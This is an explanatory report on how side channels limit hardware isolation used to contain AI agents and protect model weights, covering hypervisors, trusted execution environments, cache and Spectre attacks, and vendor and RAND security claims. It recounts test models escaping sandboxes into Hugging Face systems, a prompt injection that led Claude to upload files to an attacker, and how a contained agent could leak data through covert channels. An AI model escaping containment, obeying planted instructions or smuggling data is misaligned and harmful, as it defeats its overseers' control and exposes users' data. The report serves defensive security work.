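# Side channels as a limit on hardware isolation for AI systems

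## What hardware isolation does and how information leaks around it

Hardware isolation uses features built into a processor to stop programs on one machine from reading or changing each other's data. AI companies use it to confine agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and running code. The agents run inside virtual machines, so their actions affect only a simulated computer. Companies can also use hardware isolation to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy of the model. To do this, they run the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the hardware that should keep its contents secret even from whoever operates the machine.

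Both uses depend on the processor checking attempts to access memory and blocking those that the access rules forbid. But a computation also takes time, draws power and displaces other programs' data from shared parts of the chip, and an observer can sometimes infer secret data from these effects. An unintended effect that reveals data in this way is called a side channel. Side channels can leak data even when the processor enforces every access rule, so they limit the protection hardware isolation can provide.

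### How a hypervisor separates guests

An operating system is designed to control the whole machine, including its memory, interrupts and privileged instructions, so two operating systems would conflict if they both tried to control the same hardware. A hypervisor is host software that prevents this by giving each one its own virtual machine, or guest, to control. Early hypervisors intercepted and simulated every privileged operation. Since 2006, when AMD introduced its AMD-V extensions (Intel's are VT-x), processors have had separate modes for running a guest and running the hypervisor. The guest runs at nearly full speed until something happens that the hypervisor has to handle, such as a request to a device. The processor then saves the guest's registers and returns control to the hypervisor, which handles the event and resumes the guest.

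Translating each address twice keeps memory separate, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains in detail. When a program in the guest uses an address, the guest's own tables first translate it into an address in the guest's simulated memory. A second set of tables, which the hypervisor controls, then translates that into a real location in the memory chips. The guest can change its own tables freely, but it cannot address a location that the hypervisor has left out of the second set.

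In a July 2026 talk reported by the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj explained why the company prefers this arrangement for its agents. In the simplest design, an agent starts processes directly on the host and uses the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Containers restrict what those processes can see and use, but they still share the kernel, so one successful exploit against it can break the isolation. Google's open-source tool gVisor intercepts many of the calls before they reach the kernel, but an attacker might compromise gVisor and then the host. A microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine, gives each agent its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor interface, the monitor program or the emulated disks and network cards. Bhardwaj said that escaping a microVM takes a much harder chain of exploits.

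That comparison is about software exploits. The ranking is less informative about side channels, because a guest with its own kernel still runs on a shared processor. Sharing hardware is also much of the commercial appeal. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises that its Firecracker software can run thousands of microVMs on one machine.

### How a trusted execution environment works

The hypervisor controls the second set of tables, and Asad and colleagues note that in conventional virtualisation it can read and write all of a guest's memory and registers. Anyone with enough privilege on the host, whether an administrator or an intruder, could therefore copy a model's weights out of a running guest. Cloud companies respond with background checks, access audits and divided networks, which restrict people but don't change the architecture that gives the hypervisor this access.

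*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) as one in which unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data in use and cannot alter the code. Those parties can include the hypervisor, the system's administrators and the owner of the infrastructure. The paper was published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chipmakers, cloud providers and software developers.

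Hardware isolation relies first on encryption. The memory chips hold ciphertext, and the processor decrypts data as it comes in, computes on the plaintext and encrypts the results before they leave. In AMD's design, a small separate processor on the same chip generates a key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. No software on the host can read the key.

Encryption alone leaves the host able to do damage. A hypervisor that cannot read a page of memory can still overwrite it with an older copy of itself, or quietly swap one page for another. AMD (2020) describes the remedy in its white paper on SEV-SNP, its current technology for confidential virtual machines, which are TEEs that each enclose a whole virtual machine. A single table records the owner of every four-kilobyte page of memory that guests may use. The processor consults this table and refuses any write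 by a party other than the owner. The entry also records where in the guest's simulated memory the page belongs, so a page in the wrong place triggers a fault. The rule that results is easy to state: when a guest reads a private page, it gets the value it last wrote there, or an error. Reads by the hypervisor need no check, in AMD's reasoning, because they return only ciphertext. (Newer AMD chips can withhold the ciphertext as well.)

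AMD arrived at this in steps. SEV encrypted guest memory from 2016, SEV-ES added the guest's registers in 2017, and SEV-SNP added the integrity rule. Intel's counterpart is TDX. Intel's older SGX protects an enclave, which is part of a single program. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, lists the drawbacks of enclaves that led to TEEs for whole virtual machines: developers had to restructure their applications, workloads that needed a lot of memory ran slowly, and enclaves lacked support for GPUs, the processors on which most large models run. Enclaves were still more popular in commercial use when ANSSI wrote, because they had been available for a decade. TEE features now extend to GPUs, and Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* lists the training of proprietary AI models among their uses.

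These protections help a customer only if the customer can tell a real TEE from a program imitating one, which attestation makes possible. A verifier sends a fresh challenge. The hardware measures the software in the TEE, in practice by hashing its initial contents, and signs the measurement and the challenge with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value and confirms that the challenge is its own, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. ANSSI advises giving a workload its secrets only after this check, because the host handles the workload's image unencrypted before the workload starts. For a model, that means storing the weights encrypted and releasing the decryption key only to a TEE that has passed the check.

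The measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the image contains a backdoor, the hardware will still sign its hash. The hash also does not cover memory pages that the host adds later, so each piece of measured code has to verify the next piece before starting it. ANSSI found in October 2025 that users of confidential virtual machines on public clouds could not check this whole chain. This was often because the cloud provider, which the TEE is supposed to exclude, supplied the firmware that boots the guest inside the TEE and did not release it for review.

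### Two jobs with opposite directions of trust

Hardware isolation can be used to contain an agent or to protect model weights from an operator, and the adversary is in a different place in each case. In containment, the adversary is the guest. The operator trusts the host and wants to protect it, the other guests and the outside network from the agent. In weight protection, the adversary is outside the guest and may be running the host. AWS combines the two goals in one design rule for Firecracker, which treats customer workloads as both "sacred" and "malicious", but customers have to trust the host to protect their workloads.

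Suppose a laboratory rents a server, loads a proprietary model into a confidential virtual machine and lets the model run commands there. The cloud's administrators cannot read the weights directly from memory. But if the model, or malicious code it has downloaded, sends the weights out over the virtual machine's own network connection, the TEE will not stop it. AMD's threat model treats the guest virtual machine as fully trusted, and the guest itself marks which of its memory pages are private and which it shares with the outside. Asad and colleagues make the general point that SEV-SNP protects the execution environment but does not make the program inside it any safer.

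The double translation confines a guest in a confidential virtual machine just as it does in an ordinary one, and AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can interrupt or terminate the guest at any time. The encryption adds nothing to that confinement. It may even make monitoring harder, because an operator who inspects a suspicious agent's memory from the host will find ciphertext.

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) attempts to protect in both directions by placing a second sandbox, based on the portable code format WebAssembly, inside an SEV-SNP guest. The outer layer keeps a malicious host from reaching in, and the inner one keeps untrusted code from carrying data out, under a policy that attestation ties to the machine. In the paper's benchmarks, SEV-SNP added little overhead to workloads already running in the inner sandbox. The need for a second layer suggests that SEV-SNP alone does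 not stop untrusted code in the guest from carrying data out.

In most deployments, an agent's virtual machine holds the files and commands it works with, while the weights sit on separate servers that run the model. No one can therefore assess a claim that a system is "isolated" without knowing whether the isolation is meant to keep something in or keep something out.

### Lampson's confinement problem

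The containment half of this problem is old. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could use someone else's program without it passing the customer's data to the program's owner. He assumed that the system already prevented all unauthorised access, but the program could still leak what the customer had given it. A leak is worse than a malfunction in one respect, because it generally leaves the customer without the evidence that wrong answers provide.

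Lampson listed the routes he could think of. The program might keep the data until its owner next called it. It might write to a file that the owner could read, or send the owner a message. It might encode data in the bill, since the owner has to receive one. If the system refused to open a file for reading while another program was writing to it, the program could signal ones and zeros by opening and closing files. The program could also vary how heavily it used the machine, which would transmit data to any other program able to detect the slowdown.

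Lampson divided the channels through which a program can leak data into storage channels (files and anything else one program can write and another read), legitimate channels such as a customer's bill, and covert channels, which he defined as those "not intended for information transfer at all". Later writers broadened "covert" to include storage channels, and now divide covert channels into storage and timing channels.

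An agent in a virtual machine is in much the same position as Lampson's program. Its answers and the code it returns are legitimate channels, and hypervisors do not check their content.

Lampson wrote that total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, would work but was "quite impractical", because even implicit requests for memory or processor time could carry a signal. His alternative, masking, lets the customer dictate everything the program feeds into its legitimate and covert channels. The operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. Because enforcement might take a lot of resources, he offered a less demanding option for customers willing to accept some leakage, which was to limit how much data the covert channels can carry. A program with only a slight effect on the system has to send data more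 slowly, but Lampson observed that it can still send data reliably over a noisy channel, provided the effect is not zero.

According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing the covert channel carried an "unreasonable performance penalty". Closing it would require giving each program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, and it was unclear whether that could work when users also had clocks outside the system. Later evidence mostly supports him. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) reports a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, has no storage channels of the kind it manages. The paper treats timing channels as the harder and more dangerous problem, partly because an attacker can exploit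 them remotely.

### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel and a covert channel can use the same physical effect but differ in the sender. *BETA* (2024), a paper on finding timing leaks in processors automatically, distinguishes them by intent. In a covert channel, a malicious program deliberately encodes the secret for a receiver that knows the code, while in a side channel, a trusted program, the victim, leaks the secret unintentionally during normal operation. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) treats the deliberate sender as the worst case of leakage. A defence that stops a cooperating sender should also stop an accidental one, but a defence that stops accidental leaks may not stop a cooperating sender.

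The two jobs of isolation correspond only roughly to the two types of channel. When a hostile host watches an honest inference server, the weights or the users' prompts can leak through a side channel. An agent trying to smuggle data past its network restrictions needs a covert channel and a receiver on the same hardware. But the same agent could also use a side channel to spy on neighbouring workloads.

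The Confidential Computing Consortium gives an example of a program that leaks a secret by accident. Some encryption schemes multiply a point on a curve by a secret number *n*. A simple method goes through *n* in binary, performing a doubling for each 0 and a doubling followed by an addition for each 1. Suppose this runs inside a TEE, so nobody can read *n* directly. If additions and doublings draw different amounts of power, someone measuring the processor's power use can still recover all of *n*, one bit at a time.

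Someone who can measure only the total time learns much less. If a doubling takes time *d* and an addition takes time *a*, a number with *k* bits, of which *w* are ones, takes *kd* + *wa*. The total reveals the number of ones but not their order. The Consortium says that this significantly reduces the work of guessing *n*, which seems overstated for a typical key. With 256 bits and 128 ones, the candidates fall from 2²⁵⁶ to about 2²⁵², which is still far too many to search. Knowing that a channel exists is therefore of little use without knowing how much detail it leaks.

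Performing a dummy addition for every 0 fixes the leak in this example, because every bit then takes the same time to process. Programmers call such code constant-time. It runs somewhat slower, and the application's author has to write it because the TEE does not supply it.

### Why a shared cache gives activity away

A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that keeps copies of recently used data. Reading from the nearest cache takes about a nanosecond, while fetching the same data from the memory chips can take around a hundred. Space is limited, so new data replaces old data, regardless of which program it belonged to. The speed of one program's reads therefore depends on what other programs have been doing, as *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) explains.

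Suppose a program uses a secret value to choose which entry to look up in a table. The lookup fills a particular part of the cache and displaces whatever a second program had there. When the second program reads its own data again, one of the reads is slow. Its owner learns from this which part of the cache the first program used, and therefore something about the secret. The second program has used only its own memory and a clock, so access checks don't block it.

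Memory encryption doesn't prevent this leak, because the caches sit inside the chip, where data is in plaintext, and encryption doesn't change the timing differences. Other shared parts leak in a similar way, including the branch predictors discussed below and the buffers that store recent address translations. The observer needs co-residency, which means running on the same physical machine and, for many of these parts, on the same core. A neighbouring tenant has to obtain that position, while a hostile host already has it. The host also decides when the guest runs and when to interrupt it, so it can take far cleaner measurements. AMD's white paper leaves protection against this kind of leak to the guest's software developers.

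*Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) attributes the problem to the contract between hardware and software. A processor's specification covers the results that instructions must produce but does not expose cache state to the software that would have to manage it. The paper recommends that chipmakers add mechanisms for enforcing confidentiality between programs that take turns on a core.

### How speculation leaves traces of forbidden data

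When a program reaches a branch whose condition is not yet known, the processor predicts which way the branch will go and continues executing along that path. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, leaving the program's registers and memory as if those instructions had never run. However, the data they fetched remains in the cache.

Instructions that a processor runs and then discards may have handled data that the program has no right to read. A wrong prediction can carry execution past a software check, and some processors have briefly let a forbidden value through before their own permission check took effect. If a discarded instruction then fetches a memory location that depends on the forbidden value, it leaves a trace in the cache, and a timing measurement can recover the value. In this kind of attack, called a transient execution attack, the cache is a covert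 channel and the discarded instructions are the sender. Researchers made the class public in January 2018 with Spectre and Meltdown.

An ordinary side channel leaks a secret only if the victim uses it in a revealing way, which constant-time code can prevent. Transient execution attacks can sometimes reach data that the victim merely has in memory. This difference probably matters a good deal for model weights. Ordinary matrix multiplication reads every weight in the same order whatever its value, so the pattern of reads reveals little about the weights, but a transient execution attack targets the values themselves.

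### Failures that are not side channels

Reports of broken isolation often group different kinds of failure together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had left their sandboxes and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Stack's account, the agents exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service for downloading software packages, which OpenAI had deliberately let them use. Because this was a software escape, we can learn a lot from it about the services that operators connect to a sandbox, but almost nothing about caches or even the hypervisor.

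A configuration flaw is a separate problem, in which the protection exists but nobody has switched it on, or a customer never checks the attestation report. ANSSI also points out that a TEE does not protect an application from its own weak passwords. Cryptographic mistakes are another category. ANSSI cites a case in which weak cryptography undermined the checks on AMD's processor microcode, the low-level code that runs inside the chip. Older AMD chips also had a leak that researchers call a side channel, though its cause lies in how AMD applied the cipher. The chips encrypted the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so a host that watched the ciphertext could tell when a value repeated.

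The labels matter because each problem needs a different fix. A developer can patch an escape, and an administrator can correct a setting. A cache timing channel may involve no bug, because the cache is working as designed. The remedy is to share less hardware or to make the victim's behaviour independent of its secrets.

ANSSI's list of possible attackers includes other tenants, malicious administrators, people with physical access to the hardware, and the manufacturer. A manufacturer that could copy the keys in its own chips would not need a side channel. The following boundaries are based on the other attackers and the contained agent.

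| Boundary | Adversary | Thing protected | Typical leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor around an agent's virtual machine | The agent inside | The host, other guests and the outside network | Covert signals through shared hardware; secrets of the host or a neighbour inferred from timing |
| Hypervisor between two tenants | A neighbouring guest | Each tenant's data and keys | Cache timing; transient execution |
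| TEE against the host's software | An administrator or a compromised hypervisor | Weights, prompts and keys in memory | Memory access patterns, interrupt timing and shared caches |
| TEE against physical access | Someone with hands on the running server | The same contents, and the keys behind attestation | Power use; traffic on the memory bus |

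## What chipmakers, AI developers and security standards claim

An attack on a TEE contradicts its maker's security claims only if those claims cover that kind of attack. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA promise substantial protection against hostile software on the host, but much less against side channels or attackers with physical access to the machine. AI developers and standards writers rely on these promises, sometimes without repeating what they exclude.

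### What AMD and Intel promise

AMD promises that under SEV-SNP, a hostile hypervisor can neither read a guest's private memory nor alter it unnoticed. Intel similarly says that TDX should protect a guest from the hypervisor and all other software outside the guest. Neither company promises that the host will let the guest run.

In its 2020 white paper, AMD leaves it to the guest's developers to prevent leaks through cache timing and leaks to a host that watches which pages of memory the guest uses. AMD's protections also exclude fingerprinting, in which the host works out what software a guest is running from its access patterns or the processor's performance counters.

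AMD says its encryption protects against a thief who removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere, but the company excludes physical attacks on the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and the memory chips, while a guest is running. AMD and Intel have both since told researchers who probed the bus that such attacks are outside their threat models.

Leaving side-channel defences to developers is reasonable for cryptographic libraries, whose developers have practised constant-time programming for years. It is harder to justify for an inference server, which runs a large stack of general-purpose software whose developers probably didn't consider timing leaks.

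### What NVIDIA promises for GPUs

A TEE that covered only the server's main processor would leave the weights exposed on the GPU. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the result as a single protected domain that combines the main processor's TEE with the GPU's.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains how this works on the newer Blackwell chips. NVIDIA fuses a signing key into each GPU at the factory, and no software can read it. Before a workload receives any secrets, an NVIDIA service checks a signed report from the GPU and measurements from the SEV-SNP or TDX guest that will use it. The model's owner can then send the key to decrypt it to the confidential virtual machine. Protecting weights on the GPU therefore also depends on the CPU's TEE, so any attack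 that AMD or Intel excludes from its threat model is also a gap for NVIDIA's customers.

In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises to preserve the confidentiality and integrity of models on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, even in shared clouds, and tells customers they can move a model into a TEE without changing any code. This is hard to reconcile with AMD's position that the guest's developers must deal with side channels, because a customer who changes no code gets whatever side-channel resistance the existing software already has.

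The exclusions are harder to find. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) cites NVIDIA's own documents as evidence that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Personal notes by ksayid on NVIDIA's design, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, add that data in the GPU's protected memory is in plaintext and that opening the chip package to probe that memory is out of scope. In a technical article on the H100, a Hopper GPU, NVIDIA warned that ordinary virtualisation leaves side-channel and physical attacks possible, then offered confidential computing as a solution for data in use, so a reader could easily conclude that it stops both.

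Even the digital protection varies between configurations. Blackwell systems can encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption in an alternative mode, Protected PCIe, to improve performance. A claim that a large model runs under "GPU confidential computing" is incomplete unless it specifies the mode, because a model spread over several GPUs constantly sends data across those links.

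### OpenAI's call for trusted accelerators

In *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, OpenAI called for extending trusted computing beyond the server's processor to accelerators, the GPUs and other chips that run models. Each accelerator would have its own cryptographic identity, so an owner could encrypt model weights for particular chips and keep them encrypted until they were loaded there. OpenAI presented this as a goal for the industry.

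NVIDIA's GPUs from before Hopper don't support confidential computing. The newer ones have an identity key and attestation, but Thiergart and colleagues found that Blackwell still relies on the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) to isolate the GPU's memory and verify its code. They want the accelerator to do both itself, so that it can block access from a compromised host. They cite Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, as evidence that this is possible. They say it is an open question whether anyone will sell accelerators that meet their requirements in time.

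### The confidential inference design

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), is the most detailed account by an AI developer of how to protect weights this way. In its design, none of three parties should have to trust the others with its secrets: the model's owner, the user who sends the model data, and the cloud company that runs the hardware.

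The owner encrypts the weights and can leave them in ordinary cloud storage. A program in a TEE on the cloud company's server fetches the encrypted weights and sends an attestation report, containing a fresh public key, to a key management service. The service checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and returns it. Only the program in the TEE can then recover the decryption key and decrypt the weights. The program's image contains no secrets, because anyone could extract them.

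The design allows several ways to get the weights to the accelerator. An accelerator with its own full TEE could receive the encrypted weights and decrypt them itself, so the server's processor would only pass along data it cannot read. Alternatively, the processor's TEE can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator, but then they exist in plaintext in both places. If the accelerator has no TEE, engineers can attach it to the processor's, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure and may allow some side-channel attacks, since the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

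The threat model gives the attacker complete control of everything outside the TEE, including the host and the network. That still leaves a lot to trust:

- the processor and accelerator, with their firmware;
- the keys that sign attestation reports;
- the program inside the TEE, along with its libraries and the machine on which someone built it;
- the key management service and whoever can change its rules.

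The proposed safeguard for the program is to let all parties read the source code and to make the build reproducible, so that each can compile it and compare the results. The key service is harder to secure. If it belongs to the cloud company, an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit one policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE.

In their paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic list side channels among the "systemic" risks, which come with the underlying components. They name cache attacks on the processor, side-channel attacks on the accelerator's isolated memory, and cold boot attacks, which read data that lingers in memory chips after the power goes off. They mainly advise watching for disclosed vulnerabilities and installing patches quickly. Patching helps with a flaw that a manufacturer can fix, but not with a cache that leaks while working as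 designed. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe hardware isolation as including protection against side-channel attacks, which is more than AMD offers for SEV-SNP.

When Irregular announced the paper, it made a stronger claim than the paper does, writing that inference in a TEE remains "completely invisible to the outside world". The paper quotes the Confidential Computing Consortium's more modest goal of making attacks on running data economically or logically unviable. Because that goal concerns the attacker's costs, a published attack counts against it to the extent that the attack is cheap and practical.

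Tinfoil (2025), which sells confidential AI services, defends TEEs on similar grounds. It concedes that side-channel attacks exist but argues that an intruder must first take over the host and then extract a signal from the noise of a busy production system. This is a good argument about outside intruders, but it is weaker against the cloud operator, who already controls the host and can decide what else runs there.

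### RAND's five security levels

Most later work uses the scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI, then described the protection needed against each of five increasingly capable groups of attackers.

| Level | Attackers a system should withstand | Selected measures for the weights |
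|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption in storage and over untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Stronger encryption; keys in a management system; weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing; separate hardware; a physical limit on outgoing data |
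| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network or specialised secure devices; measures against side channels |

RAND first includes confidential computing at security level 4 (SL4), "when available", and sets three conditions. The trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the TEE and never leave it. The TEE may run only signed, audited code that outputs nothing except the model's responses.

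RAND noted at the time of publication that GPU products did not meet the first condition, and commercial threat models still excluded physical attacks in March 2026. The second condition rules out the convenient version of the inference design, in which an outside service holds the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that SL4 effectively requires a key service inside the TEE, which is difficult to build on some current products because they lack persistent storage. A company can therefore use confidential computing without reaching SL4, even on this one measure.

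RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND study, so the study and the inference paper are not fully independent endorsements.

RAND treats side channels mainly as signals that escape from a protected area. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* describes RAND's classification, which groups side channels with wiretaps and attacks on disconnected networks, and includes leaked electromagnetic emissions. SL4 requires protecting the weights from eavesdropping and from only the simplest attacks on such emissions. SL5 requires dedicated hardware at the external connections to add noise and delays, and inference time must not depend on the values of the weights. Inference time could still vary with a user's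 prompt, because RAND was concerned with the theft of weights.

RAND mostly avoids shared hardware. An SL4 setup keeps the weights physically separate, for example on a dedicated server, and a cloud service qualifies only if the customer's machines have at least their own room. No other tenant then shares the hardware, but a compromised host can still observe the TEE it runs.

Some of RAND's measures are hard to test as written. For example, RAND asks for its specialised SL5 devices to have an enclosure that meets level 6 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment that has only four levels.

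### What has changed since 2024

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the task force's work. Thiergart and colleagues' preliminary draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and lists side channels among the routes of attack.

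The draft requires much more of accelerators than RAND did. They must encrypt traffic between chips, resist tampering wherever data is in plaintext, and run only signed code. The draft argues that signed code alone is not enough, because a hostile host could combine several permitted operations to extract data. It suggests having the accelerator's firmware enforce an approved sequence of operations, or allowing only larger, combined operations that someone has verified. Either would prevent an attack that attestation misses when it checks each program separately.

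The draft calls for housing the accelerators in rooms with electromagnetic shielding, on a network with no outside connections. The machines that handle weights sit in a further isolated zone, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Thiergart and colleagues intend this limit to prevent model theft even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attempt. It depends on their stated assumption that a model is much larger than the output that legitimately crosses the boundary. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

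The limit protects large secrets better than small ones. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the techniques behind a model. Those techniques can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The limit also gives less protection to a decryption key, which is only a few dozen bytes long.

By August 2026 RAND had become more optimistic about SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that organisations can build such facilities now from proven technologies, including strict partitioning and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. These facilities require fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The argument applies to specially built sites that only run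 trained models, not to a TEE in an ordinary cloud.

Government guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, compares threats to AI data centres with threats to older supercomputers. NIST's agenda for a July 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3.

### What developers claim for virtual machines

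Developers make more limited claims about containment. OpenAI's Bhardwaj said only that microVMs make an escape much harder than containers do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company chose each product's isolation based on what its users can be expected to judge. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude models run code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's own computer in a lighter sandbox. Cowork serves office workers who may not understand the commands an agent proposes, so Anthropic put a full virtual machine on the user's desktop.

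Anthropic wanted a boundary that would hold even if Claude behaved badly. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user shares, and the user's passwords stay outside it. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest's kernel and should still work if an agent takes full control of the guest. Anthropic later moved the software that directs the agent out of the virtual machine for reliability, but kept code execution inside.

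Anthropic does not consider the virtual machine sufficient, so it combines environmental limits with safeguards in the model and controls on outside content. In one example it gives, an attacker hid instructions and an API key, a credential for Anthropic's online services, in a file that Cowork could read. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's account through an Anthropic address that the network rules allowed. The virtual machine worked as intended but did not prevent the upload. In Anthropic's experience, the hypervisor and gVisor have been dependable, and the weak point was a network filter that its own engineers had written.

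That record is evidence that the hypervisor is a barrier to software attacks. It provides little evidence about side channels, because the failures Anthropic recounts did not require them and an attacker with an easier route has no reason to try a side channel.

### Five claims to test

Stated with the conditions their makers attach, or ought to attach, the main claims are these:

1. A virtual machine prevents an agent that controls everything inside it from reading or changing the data of the host or of other guests. Developers offer this as one layer of containment, and they do not claim that it controls what leaves through permitted connections.
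2. A confidential virtual machine keeps weights and keys secret from an operator who controls all of the host's software. In AMD's version, the guest's own software has to prevent leaks through caches and memory access patterns.
3. Attestation lets the owner of a model release its decryption key only to a genuine TEE running approved software. This assumes that the signing keys remain secret, including from people with access to the machine.
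4. GPU confidential computing extends the protection to weights while an accelerator is using them. On current NVIDIA systems, this also requires the processor's TEE to hold.
5. A hardware limit on outgoing data prevents the theft of a complete frontier model within a useful time, even after other defences have failed. This assumes that the model is far larger than its legitimate output and that all outgoing data passes through the limit.

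## Leaks between virtual machines and from the host to a guest

*Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), by Thomas Ristenpart, Eran Tromer, Hovav Shacham and Stefan Savage, showed that a cloud customer could get a virtual machine placed on the same server as a chosen victim's and learn about the victim from there. The researchers rented machines from Amazon's EC2 service and worked out how its internal network addresses related to physical location. For a few dollars, they had about a 40% chance of sharing a server with a target. They could then use the shared cache to tell how busy the target was and estimate the traffic to its website. On their own test machine they also detected the timing of keystrokes, but they did not recover any cryptographic keys.

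A provider could make its network harder to map, but the paper's preferred remedy was to let customers pay for a server that nobody else uses. Amazon and Google both sell that option today. An AI company that packs its agents into microVMs often runs them beside other agents' tasks, so an agent may have co-residency without having to look for it.

### Cache attacks that recovered keys

In 2012 Yinqian Zhang, Ari Juels, Michael Reiter and Ristenpart used one virtual machine to recover a decryption key from another. In their laboratory setup, the two guests ran on the Xen hypervisor and took turns on one core. The victim's code performed different operations for different bits of its key, and each operation left a different pattern in the core's instruction cache.

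In 2014, Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner published Flush+Reload, an attack that worked between cores because it used the cache that all the cores on a chip share. It also needed the attacker and the victim to share a page of memory. Some hypervisors created shared pages by storing a single copy of any page that was identical in several guests, such as part of a widely used encryption library. Yarom and Falkner recovered most of the bits of an RSA private key by observing a single use of the key.

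Cloud operators could remove the shared pages by no longer merging memory between customers. Developers could rewrite encryption libraries to be constant-time. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes one such library, s2n-tls, whose timing countermeasures the company checks with formal proofs. The caches stayed shared, so software that was not constant-time remained exposed.

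### Spectre and the shared branch predictor

Spectre attacks, made public in January 2018, can leak data even from constant-time code. The variant that matters most for virtual machines is branch target injection, also called Spectre v2. Programs often jump to a destination that they compute as they run, and the processor's branch predictor predicts that destination from earlier jumps. If two programs share the predictor, one can make misleading jumps that cause the other to briefly run the wrong piece of its own code, which can leak its data through the cache.

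Intel and AMD responded by adding controls to the predictor. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023), a survey of these attacks and defences, describes one control that acts when the processor switches between an ordinary program and the kernel, and another that separates two threads on the same core. The second is necessary because simultaneous multithreading (SMT) lets one core run two instruction streams at once. The survey also reports that Mambretti and colleagues found variants that the first control did not stop, and that later attacks steered the kernel using the kernel's own branches, so separating it from other programs did not help.

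These controls mostly distinguish between privileged and unprivileged code. A virtualised server also has to distinguish between host and guest, so it must keep at least four kinds of code apart: the guest's programs, the guest's kernel, the host's programs and the host's kernel.

### VMScape

In September 2025, Jean-Claude Graf, Sandro Rüegge, Ali Hajiabadi and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich tested which kinds of code could influence one another's branch predictions, and showed that processors did not separate all four kinds. According to their abstract, reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, existing hardware protections dealt with the most obvious case of a guest influencing the host's predictions, but a guest could still influence predictions in the host's ordinary programs.

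On many Linux servers, the hypervisor includes KVM, which runs in the host's kernel and switches guests on and off the processor, and a separate program, usually QEMU, which imitates the disks and network cards. On every AMD Zen processor up to Zen 5, the branch predictor did not distinguish between the host and a guest. Linux already protected ordinary programs from each other by clearing the predictor when it switched between them. The Linux kernel documentation page *VMSCAPE* explains that this did not protect QEMU, because QEMU can start running without such a switch when a guest pauses for the host to handle something.

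The researchers built an attack on this gap and named it VMScape. From inside a guest, they read the memory of an unmodified QEMU process on a Zen 4 host at 32 bytes per second. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* quotes their result: they found and extracted the key that QEMU used to encrypt a disk in 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes, with the software in its default configuration. A disk key is at most a few dozen bytes long, so reading it takes a second or two at that speed, and nearly all of the time must have gone into preparation and searching. (A terabyte of model weights would take about a thousand years.)

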